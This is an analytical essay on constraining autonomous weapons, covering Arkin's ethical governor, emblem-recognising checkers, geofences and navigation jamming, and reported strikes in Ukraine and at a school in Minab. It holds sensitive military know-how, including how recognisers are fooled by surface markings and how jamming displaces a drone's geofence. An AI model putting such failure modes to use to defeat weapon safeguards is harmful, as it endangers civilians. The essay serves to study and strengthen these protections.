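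Having a pilot on board makes these flights safer but makes their results harder to apply to an uncrewed weapon. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another while a filter prevented collisions. The plan added extra space so that a safety pilot on either aircraft could recover if the test broke a safety boundary, and it called for simulating every scenario first. A pilot who takes over early prevents an accident but also ends the trial before anyone learns whether the filter would have worked. Researchers could avoid this by using an uncrewed aircraft over empty ground, or by setting the boundary far enough from any real danger that the pilot can safely wait to see whether the filter fails.

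## Prototype rule-checkers that can block a weapon's release

The filters in those tests acted on movement, but a check on firing belongs between the software that picks a target and the controls that release the weapon. The best-documented design of this kind is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed from 2007, with US Army funding. They named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The survey *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that researchers generally credit Arkin's design as the first implementation of ethical reasoning by a machine.

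### How the governor decides

The governor is handwritten logic that every attack proposed by the weapon's software must pass through. It first turns sensor reports, the mission's geography and outside intelligence into plain statements. The recognition software gives each object a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty, for which planners set a threshold before the mission. With a threshold of 0.9, a launcher scored at 0.93 produces the statement "target is discriminated", and one scored at 0.85 does not. Other statements give the target's location, such as "target is within the kill zone" (the permitted area) or "target is near a medical facility".

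The governor then tests these statements against its prohibitions. Those based on the laws of war stay in memory between missions, and two people must authorise any change to them. Others come from the rules of engagement for a single mission, including a ban on attacking anything outside the mission's boundaries. Each prohibition is a short logical formula. The one for cultural sites applies when the target is discriminated and close to a cultural landmark. If even one prohibition applies, the weapon holds fire, so it does not fire on the launcher in the hospital car park, however high the launcher's score.

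A target that passes must also be covered by an obligation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If no obligation applies, the weapon holds fire even though nothing forbids the shot. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, require this so that an identifiable person has accepted responsibility for each reason for which the weapon may kill. Before the mission, the operator must read and accept each obligation in turn, then type their name.

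If the programmers forget an obligation, the weapon holds fire when it could lawfully shoot, but if they forget a prohibition, such as the one on dams, the checker lets it fire on a convoy crossing a dam.

The last step checks proportionality. The governor starts with the most effective weapon on board, tries every release position from which it would destroy the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the lowest estimated harm. It then compares that harm with the limit in a table of military necessity, graded from 1 to 5. Grade 1 allows no collateral damage, grade 2 low damage, grades 3 and 4 medium, and grade 5 high. If the harm is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if none is left, it holds fire.

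The researchers describe the table's values as purely hypothetical. At grade 5 the table rules nothing out, so whoever assigns that grade leaves only the prohibitions in force. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concluded that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge proportionality. The table is consistent with that conclusion, because it only contains judgements that somebody made in advance for whole classes of cases.

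The governor also checks each attack separately, so at grade 2, ten attacks that each cause low collateral damage would all pass, regardless of the total damage. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes keeping a running total of a machine's deviations to cover this gap.

### A cemetery and a hospital

Arkin's group tested the governor in simulated missions in which an uncrewed aircraft ordered an attack on every enemy it recognised. In one, the aircraft detects fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery inside its kill zone. The scenario re-creates a case that the press reported in 2006, when US forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor applies the prohibition on attacking cultural sites and blocks the attack.

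In another scenario, the aircraft finds a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejects a release position from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital. It keeps searching until it finds one that spares both buildings, then permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

The hospital test in this scenario used the radius of structural damage. The bomb's radius is about 150 metres in the prototype's illustrative figures, but it can hurt civilians out to about 610 metres. A strike 180 metres from a hospital would therefore pass the test. Patients in the hospital's garden would count only in the casualty estimate, which a high enough necessity grade can outweigh. The 85-metre margin in the opening example is a stricter kind of test because it starts from the distance at which the weapon can injure people.

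The simulator supplied the positions of the cemetery, the hospital and the taxi, and the aircraft identified its targets correctly. The scenarios are therefore good evidence that the logic reached the right answer from correct facts, but they do not measure how often the facts would be correct.

### The operator's override

An operator can override the governor in either direction. One person can cancel a permitted attack at once, with no explanation. Forcing a forbidden attack takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off each rule that the attack would break, and the system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the power to force an attack, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

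In the design's logic, an override reverses the governor's current output, which is risky if that output changes just before the override arrives. Suppose the governor has permitted a shot at a launcher on the road, and the operator presses override to stop it. If the launcher enters the hospital grounds just before the signal arrives, the governor will already have switched to forbidding the shot, and the override would permit it. The two-person rule should catch this error, but separate signals for "stop" and "authorise" would make it impossible.

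### A checker is only as good as its facts

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the main objection to the governor by asking how anyone can ensure that the robot classifies a situation correctly, when fighters may wear no uniform and even people struggle to tell them from civilians. If the recogniser gives a school bus a score of 0.95 as a launcher, the condition "target is discriminated" becomes true, and every later step works correctly but leads to the wrong result.

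Arkin's group called accurate recognition a major assumption of their research and argued that machines would ultimately achieve it. Their design partly addresses uncertain recognition by having the weapon hold fire below a set threshold, when it can also manoeuvre for a better view. It can wait because a robot has no life to defend and, as Arkin and colleagues argue, can be designed to put civilians' safety above its own survival.

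Waiting helps with uncertain sightings but doesn't prevent confident mistakes. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would still let through a bus mistaken for a target with a score of 0.995. As with the filters described earlier, poor recognition weakens rules about kinds of target much more than rules about mapped places.

Arkin and colleagues kept neural networks and similar learning out of the ethical components, and allowed the rules to change only between missions, with the operator informed. The rules are therefore a hard constraint, but a trained network can supply some of the facts that trigger them. Later work does not always address this problem. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) assumes the hardest part is solved by giving the autonomous weapon in its test case a "trusted" target recognition system that supplies reliable scores for proportionality.

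### A weapon that looks for a red cross

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue for a much simpler checker. They regard Arkin's governor as the most advanced prototype of "maximally just" autonomy, and they think so much machine reasoning could introduce fatal errors. With their "minimally just" weapon, people would choose the target and weigh the harm. The weapon would carry a recogniser for protected symbols, protected sites and signs of surrender, and would abort the attack if it found one that the planners had not expected.

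The rule "hold fire on seeing a red cross" is fixed, but a trained network would decide whether a red cross is in view. Retraining the network changes where the rule applies, so the limit depends on learning. The network may also fail to recognise a hospital when snow covers its emblem, whereas a no-fire zone drawn on a map would still cover the building. Most schools, homes and buses carry no emblem, so the rule would not protect them.

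A recogniser can, however, protect places that nobody has mapped. Suppose a district has 20 clinics, planners have mapped 15 of them, and the recogniser detects a clinic's emblem four times in five. The map alone leaves five clinics unprotected, the recogniser alone leaves an average of four, and the two together leave an average of one. The hospital in the legal examples that moved to a school across town would gain some protection if its staff had hung out a flag.

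The recogniser's mistakes are also less dangerous here than in target selection, because it can only cancel an attack. If it misses a clinic's emblem, the clinic is no worse off than it would be with an ordinary weapon, provided commanders haven't relaxed their other checks because they trust the device.

An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is a war crime, and that armies could expose it by comparing suspicious sites with the Red Cross's information. The risk of such misuse is also why their weapon reacts only to unexpected emblems. If planners have already seen the emblem and judged it false, the attack goes ahead. This limits the misuse, but a real hospital could still be attacked if a planner wrongly judged its emblem false, even when the recogniser works perfectly.

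Small changes to an object's surface can also fool a recogniser. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put markings that resembled ordinary wear on stop signs, and a network read every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Another team then ran software that first locates a sign in the whole scene, as a weapon would have to, and it recognised the stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz find this reassuring but accept that more research is needed. They propose publishing the recognition software and its data so that everyone can test and harden them, though this would also give attackers an exact copy to practise on.

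An emblem designed for machines could reduce the dependence on images. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes one that works across several frequencies, with encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. Ordinary code can verify an authenticated signal without interpreting images. But jamming could block the signal, and a medical team might not want to broadcast its position to an enemy it doesn't trust.

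### Allow, forbid or ask

Military training software already offers a choice of responses to a fire mission aimed into a no-fire zone. The SimCT manual for VBS2Combined Arms, a simulator in which trainees call for artillery fire, describes three settings. "Allow" lets the mission proceed, "Disallow" rejects it with an error message, and "Prompt user" opens a box where the user chooses whether to fire anyway. The simulator also records the time, unit and gun for each round that passes through a zone.

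These settings control simulated guns with an instructor at the keyboard. An armed drone may lose its radio link, which matters most for the third setting.

| Setting | With a radio link | Without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Fires and reports the violation | Fires; the record stays on board, and a loitering munition may destroy it on impact |
| Forbid | Holds fire | Holds fire, using the map it took off with |
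| Ask | Waits for an answer | Nobody can answer, so a default chosen beforehand decides |

Without a link to the operator, the "ask" setting works like one of the other two settings. A designer who wants "ask" to remain a limit has to treat no reply as a refusal, even when the operator is just slow to answer.

Arkin's ethical governor blocks weapon release by default, but two people can overrule it. If the communications link fails, nobody can force a forbidden shot or stop a permitted one. The governor still approves attacks that satisfy its rules, even when the target is a misidentified bus.

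Two proposals treat this situation differently. *Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), would turn a mission plan into executable clauses that fix its area, period and classes of target. A component on the weapon would check the clauses before each act, with or without a link. The drone could go on choosing launchers inside its permitted area until its time ran out. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026 and that has not become law, would restrict the drone further. An uncrewed weapon that lost communications could select and engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. But the bill also refers to "general classes" of targets, so lawyers could dispute whether an operator who picked "rocket launchers" before take-off had selected the launcher the drone later found.

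### Newer programmes and what they have tested

DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the most prominent recent programme, measures compliance but does not enforce it. It develops benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme's manager said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA awarded seven contracts and stressed that the programme builds neither weapons nor their algorithms (DARPA, 2024).

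Kitware, one of the seven contractors, has since produced a working benchmark with partners and DARPA funding. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated four-rotor drone through 215 configurations of a search for military targets such as a mobile radar. The drone classified enemy and civilian objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in the easier configurations. The researchers concluded that it should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be.

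The drone mostly had correct information but failed to use it, so the usual objection to rule-checkers, that the facts may be wrong, carries less weight here. Its conditions for engaging a target were a confident detection, sightings from several angles and a consistent label from frame to frame, and none concerned bystanders. Diller and colleagues did not test a handwritten rule against marking a target within a set distance of a recognised civilian, but the information needed to apply one was good, at least in this simulator.

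The benchmark reports the difficulty of the tests a drone passed separately from the share it passed. In the worked example, a drone that passes two tests rated 30 and 80 scores 30 for difficulty, the lower of the two. If it fails the easier test, its difficulty score rises to 80 while the share passed falls to half, so an officer who looked only at the difficulty score would choose the worse performance.

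Other researchers are writing rules of engagement for systems built on language models. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) sets out ten for a simulated checkpoint. Under one, operator instructions cannot override the rules, an option Arkin and colleagues thought might be wise. Another forbids entering restricted zones "unless a verified threat is present", so a mistaken detection could permit entry. The framework retrieves the written rules for one language model and uses a second to judge whether the first model's decisions comply. Because learned models interpret the fixed text, the rules are not a hard constraint.

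A stricter method is to translate the rules into code that checks each command just before the system carries it out. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes languages for writing such rules, such as listing the kinds of action that need prior authorisation, but notes that researchers have tested them in only a narrow range of operating conditions. It also describes "behavioral contracts", which a system satisfies with at least a stated probability. If a system has a 99.9 per cent chance of satisfying its contract on each mission, and breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 missions is about 63 per cent. As protection for a hospital, such a contract is closer to the training budgets described earlier than to a geofence.

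Blycha and colleagues propose adding a requirement that several designated officers approve certain engagements, each through a separately run checker, so that one compromised component could not authorise force. They list empirical validation among their open questions.

Companies that build uncrewed combat aircraft have reached flight tests. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design I* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes geofences and abort mechanisms as ways to build the laws of war into a weapon from the start. Shield AI's Hivemind software has independent monitors that keep its behaviour within preset limits. In February 2026, Anduril's uncrewed YFQ-44A switched in flight between Hivemind and Anduril's own software and completed the same mission points under both. The test is useful evidence that one aircraft can carry interchangeable autonomy software, but as Mako describes it, it did not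 include an attempt to fire at a forbidden target. Both companies' designs leave the authorisation of lethal force to a person.

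## Autonomous weapons released into a set area

Armed forces have used weapons that attack without a further human decision for decades. According to the ICRC, they typically use them only against missiles and other projectiles, military radars, and warships. Most of these weapons operate where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. Examples include guns that defend ships against incoming missiles at close range and systems on armoured vehicles that shoot down rockets.

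How well a weapon distinguishes military from civilian objects depends heavily on where it is used. A ship's gun that fires at anything small and fast heading straight for the hull can use simple recognition criteria, because almost no civilian object over open sea behaves that way. A sensor that mistakes one civilian object in a thousand for a target would make about 1.4 false matches a day beside a road with one civilian vehicle a minute, but only one every 500 days at a spot in the ocean where two civilian craft pass each day.

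A fixed gun's crew can study its surroundings in advance because it fires only at what comes within range, whereas a drone carries its recogniser wherever it navigates. The ICRC warns that armed forces are using autonomous weapons against more types of target and in more situations, and gives loitering munitions as an example. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quoted in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), says AI drones can engage a target "that was not predetermined".

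Mobile weapons can also detect objects well beyond their assigned area. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the range of onboard target recognition at an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and at two kilometres in the best conditions. A drone that moves throughout a permitted area two kilometres square and recognises objects a kilometre away in every direction covers about 15 square kilometres, but may fire into only four of them. At one kilometre, an error of one degree in the camera's angle moves the calculated aim point sideways by about 17 metres. As range increases, the boundary check therefore has to exclude more objects, using less exact measurements of their positions.

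Some developers already combine learned target selection with an area set by people. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target while relying on a map drawn by people. The strike does not show whether the map would have stopped the drone from attacking a target outside the set area.

### The test near Bakhmut

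In 2024, Ukraine reportedly sent ten quadcopters to attack whatever they found in a chosen area near the eastern cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The attack became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises the interview. The drones flew to the front line on a programmed route and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, which was meant to detect and attack any target in the area, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026).

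Nobody could watch or stop the drones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." Ukrainian pilots later flew other drones over the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The deaths are therefore inferred from what those later flights found. According to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, Kokhanovskyy said that his present company took no part in the test but that he had first-hand knowledge of it. He also has a commercial interest in the subject. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack. That article qualifies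 his account with "if true", whereas OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the test the first confirmed case of AI systems killing people in combat.

It is uncertain whether the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone was the first autonomous weapon to kill someone. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, and that such weapons had hunted retreating fighters the year before. The panel did not establish that a drone operating in that mode had killed anyone.

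If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the area's boundary was the main protection for people nearby. He said of the drone, "Everything it sees will be killed." Taken literally, that means the software did not have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, because whoever chose the area had assumed that everyone in it was an enemy. Some civilians stayed in Chasiv Yar through the fighting of 2024, so someone would have needed to check that assumption street by street.

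It is also unknown whether the drones stayed inside the area. If each drone could attack only once, and each of the three reported targets took one drone, the other seven are unaccounted for. They may have hit the same truck, crashed, found nothing or struck something elsewhere. The pilots inspected the target area, so they could easily have missed a body two kilometres outside it. The test provides some evidence that drones of this kind can kill without supervision, but almost no evidence of how well a boundary contained them.

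InternetUA also reports that it is unclear how the drones compared with human pilots at choosing and hitting targets, and that such missions risk killing friendly troops or civilians. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions. Tom's Hardware reports that other officials at the press event indicated the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

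### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Local news covered the attack the same day, before anyone had publicly connected it with AI. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) gave a first count of two dead and nine injured. The evidence for the strike and its victims is therefore good, and it does not depend on the later claims about how the drone worked.

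Those claims come from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, based on the findings of Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets them out in detail. The drone was a Molniya, a small, cheap fixed-wing aircraft, and it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had video cameras and a small commercial Nvidia computer, but no antennas for contact with an operator.

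The computer's memory was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said it held images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course, and code listing the kinds of target it had learned to recognise. They believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular site, such as a petrol station, where it picks the final target itself. This drone had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks but never reached them. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a building near the station.

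The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone flying to preset coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either. The camera and the list of targets are better evidence of learned target selection, but the code shows only what the drone was built to do. The drone may have hit the wall while heading for a tank it had recognised or while still navigating towards the station, and public evidence doesn't establish which.

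The physical evidence is also incomplete, since Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its own. Some later coverage left out this uncertainty. The headline of Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency story, presents the drones' autonomy as Ukraine's view, but the headline of Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) states it as fact. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) states that the drone independently selected and struck the station, although the operators had reportedly chosen the station and the drone missed it.

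Ukraine believes Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days after the fatal strike, another drone hit a petrol station in the city, killing one person and injuring three (UNN, *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье*, 2026). The report does not connect the second drone with AI, but it does suggest that Russian forces were attacking petrol stations deliberately, whichever software guided the aircraft.

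### Which limit would have prevented the deaths

An exclusion zone around the petrol station would have kept the drone away, but the people who programmed the mission had chosen the station as its target. A more plausible zone would have covered the place where the victims were sheltering, which Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, describes as close to the wall that the drone hit. Maps don't show where people will take cover during an attack, so planners would have had to mark every place where they might.

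Suppose the planners had marked that shelter, which was 40 metres from the tanks. If the warhead could injure people within 30 metres and the position error was 15 metres, the shelter would need a 45-metre buffer. The tanks would fall inside it, so the software would have rejected the target before take-off. If the tanks had been 100 metres away, the attack could have gone ahead, and the limit would have had to control the drone's path as well as its aim point. A check on the aim point alone would have passed, because the drone was aimed at the tanks, outside the buffer, and not at the wall.

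A ban on attacking civilian fuel sites would have addressed the decision to send the drone. It would also have been easier to enforce here than a ban on attacking buses, because the drone reportedly carried a list of objects to attack, and an engineer could have deleted propane tanks from it. A drone without that entry may still misidentify a tank as something else on the list, but it won't search for tanks. The ICRC's proposed restriction to targets that are military by nature would also have excluded propane tanks. Removing the entry would not have made the drone better at avoiding walls, though, so the ban would have saved these three people only if it also kept the drone from flying to the station.

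A time limit would probably have made no difference. The drone exploded during its approach, so a limit would have helped only if it had expired before the drone reached the city. Time limits are more useful against a drone that finds nothing at the expected place and keeps searching.

A rule that forbids attacks without a working radio link would have stopped this mission at take-off, because the drone had no antenna. Its designers chose to leave out the antenna so that the defender would have no radio link to jam. An army that builds such drones has already rejected the rule. Even if the army fitted a radio, it would still have to decide what the drone should do if the link failed over a city.

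The collision itself is a reason to keep the warhead disarmed until the drone has confirmed both its position and a target in front of it. A disarmed drone might have hit the wall without exploding, as some of the other drones did for whatever reason, and would have been much less likely to kill three people. The position check would have to be accurate to within metres, because the wall was close to the station.

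Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, observes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and doubts that criminal law, which looks for intent, can deal with such deaths. A geofence can hold a weapon to its owner's intentions when the software fails, but it cannot protect people whom those intentions endanger. The owner's intentions put the people at the petrol station in danger, and the software's failure then moved the explosion to where they were sheltering.

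### Limits written in coordinates

In August 2025, a drone crashed in a field in south-eastern Estonia, tens of kilometres from the Russian border, without hurting anyone. Estonia's Internal Security Service said it was probably Ukrainian and had been heading for targets in Russia. The service said Russian interference with satellite navigation and other electronic warfare had probably diverted it.

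In another case, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during one night in September 2025. Belarus said that electronic warfare had sent drones off course, while Poland's government called the incursion deliberate. Wreckage seldom settles such a dispute, and a state that deliberately sent a drone across a border would have good reason to blame jamming.

Errors this large are far more than a safety margin can cover. An error of 500 metres already left the hospital drone nowhere to fire, and an error of 50 kilometres is a hundred times larger. Every outline on the drone's map would then match the wrong piece of ground, so the drone could be over a town in another country while its software placed it inside the permitted area and away from every hospital.

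A drone can hold fire if it detects that it has lost its position. But an autopilot with the correct position would normally steer back to its route, so a long diversion suggests that the calculated position was wrong or that the aircraft could no longer control its flight. If the position was wrong, the geofence may have been using the same wrong position. The check would then find no violation, and the logs would show the drone within its limits throughout.

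The ICRC argues that wartime hazards such as deliberate deception, hacking and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Nobody was trying to mislead the aircraft in the flight tests over California, so those tests are weaker evidence about a geofence's position data than about its control of the aircraft.

The terrain images in the Russian drones offer a partial remedy, because a drone that compares its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground can estimate its position without satellites. Armies have a military reason to adopt such methods, since CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. But snow, smoke or bomb damage can cause position errors by making the ground look different from the stored pictures. If a trained network does the matching,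 the geofence, like the targeting, depends on machine learning.

A designer can use the two methods to check each other. For example, the drone might be allowed to fire only when its satellite position and its image position agree to within 50 metres. A false signal that shifted the satellite position by 10 kilometres would then block the attack. A broken satellite receiver would also block it, even if the image position were perfect. A commander who expects jamming on every mission would be tempted to drop the satellite check, and the drone would then have only the images to tell whether it was inside the boundary.

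### Engagements that leave no record

Most public evidence about these weapons comes from attacks that left a body, a crater or a wreck. The OECD's database lists the Bakhmut test and the Zaporizhzhia strike because people died. If a drone finds a launcher in a hospital car park and its geofence blocks the shot, there is no trace for a reporter or an investigator to find. The army may record the blocked shot, but armies rarely publish such records.

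Nobody can calculate how often a limit fails without knowing how many shots it blocked. Suppose reporters learn of two attacks inside exclusion zones during a war, but not of the attempts the software blocked. If it blocked 40, it failed in 2 of 42 cases, or about 5 per cent. If it blocked only three, it failed in 2 of 5, or 40 per cent.

Some failures leave no usable record. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that when a drone flies without contact behind enemy lines, it can be impossible to verify afterwards what it detected or targeted. The impact may destroy its memory, and the enemy usually recovers the wreck. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian experts could read the code because some drones had failed to explode and their data was not encrypted. If the manufacturer had encrypted it, the experts would have had much less to examine.

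Drones that return to base could provide better evidence. Their logs could record each target the software proposed, the drone's calculated position and its likely error, and whether the boundary blocked the shot. An outside reviewer could then compare the logged position with an independent track of the flight to find cases where the software applied the boundary in the wrong place. One-way drones would have to transmit this record before impact, which they can't do while keeping the radio silence that protects them from jamming.

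## Strikes on protected sites and the failure of exclusion lists

People, not a learned policy acting alone, chose the targets in the strikes described here. The strikes are still useful evidence about fixed limits, because a drone's exclusion zones would come from the same kinds of records staff officers use to keep human crews away from schools and hospitals. The proofs about filters assume those records are correct.

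In 2015, a US aircraft shelled a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that US forces had correctly recorded as protected. An automatic block would probably have prevented that attack, but not the one in Minab, Iran, in 2026, where US planners had a school on their list of targets.

### A school recorded as a military building

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks harm to civilians, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media had reported at least 175 deaths, and a local prosecutor later gave a final figure of 156. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that eight munitions experts who studied a video of a strike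 on a building near the school thought it showed a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks.

The school building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base beside it. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites satellite images showing that by 2016 the school had its own boundary walls and three gated entrances. The New York Times (2026) found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, a sports field had appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website and had been visible online for years.

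The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so accounts of what went wrong rely mainly on anonymous officials. Several described the preliminary findings to The New York Times. They said the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had sent data coding the building as military to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there then used the outdated data to create the target coordinates, the officials said.

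The Washington Post's sources were less consistent. One said planners had identified the building as a factory and approved it for attack. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and could not tell whether the missile had hit the wrong building. If planners meant to hit a nearby depot, listing the school as an exclusion zone could have stopped the missile. But if they entered the school's coordinates because they believed it was a military building, exclusion zones drawn from the same data would have left it out. The preliminary findings support the second explanation.

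### How the old entry survived

A US official quoted in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) said that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that other staffs and agencies did not learn enough about this. In a July letter to the defense secretary, US senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

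It is unclear who was responsible for correcting the entry. Every site in the DIA's target database is assigned to an agency that must keep its information current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that this site was probably assigned to either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA. Central Command's officers also had a duty to check what they received, using recent images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency if the data was old. With so many people responsible, each could have assumed that someone else had looked. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.

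The targeting databases did contain warnings. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two sources said they did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting, describes the warnings as alerts in the software that staff use to develop targets. A commander could see an alert and carry on, much as with the "prompt user" setting in the artillery simulator.

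A programmer could make such an alert binding, so that the software refuses any target whose entry is more than, say, 90 days old. This rule depends only on the entry's date, so the software would not have to recognise anything. But commanders would find it hard to accept at the start of a war. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. If rechecking one target took two hours, rechecking them all would take 11,000 hours, or 11 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day.

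The rule would also have a loophole, since the school's entry would count as fresh again if staff revalidated it without looking at new images. A safer rule would test the date of the newest photograph that an analyst had compared with the entry, because any clear image from 2016 or later would have shown the new walls.

### The role of AI and of staff cuts

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, AI-assisted software that combines intelligence from many sources, to identify its most important targets. According to the Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, and the US version runs partly on Anthropic's language model Claude.

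This does not mean that AI identified the school as a target. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. AI could plausibly have contributed by speeding up planning, because people have less time to check each old entry when planning takes hours instead of weeks, but no public evidence shows that this happened with the school's entry.

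The Trump administration had also cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts had ended the office's work on updating no-strike lists, and that people there knew the list was out of date. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the wider programme, which ended in 2025, called for mapping where civilians were in real time. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

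Another former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of these changes. The dates support a weaker conclusion, because the error in the entry had already gone uncorrected for years before the cuts. The cuts did remove people who might have found it before the war.

### Whether the school was on the no-strike list

The school was probably missing from the no-strike list, though no public statement by the US government appears to settle this. The official who spoke to the Associated Press said the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school, and US forces are supposed to check every target against the latest list. If the school was on the list, someone must have skipped that check or ignored its result.

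The target list and the no-strike list may also share a source of error. If analysts use the same functional codes in the intelligence database for both, one wrong code can put a school on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list. A filter using that no-strike list would not block the attack. Exclusion zones provide an independent check only if they draw on a source of information other than the database used for targeting.

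Public maps are one such source. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to have software compare targets with services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. If the software flagged 2 per cent of the 5,500 targets, analysts would have 110 sites to check. If each check took two hours, 100 analysts could finish in a morning, but they would need 11 days to check every target.

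Making the public map binding would be riskier for the army, because an enemy might be able to label its own barracks as a school. The software could instead delay the attack until someone had looked at a recent image. That would probably have been enough in Minab, where the sports field and separate entrances were visible from above. It would do less to protect a village clinic that no public map shows.

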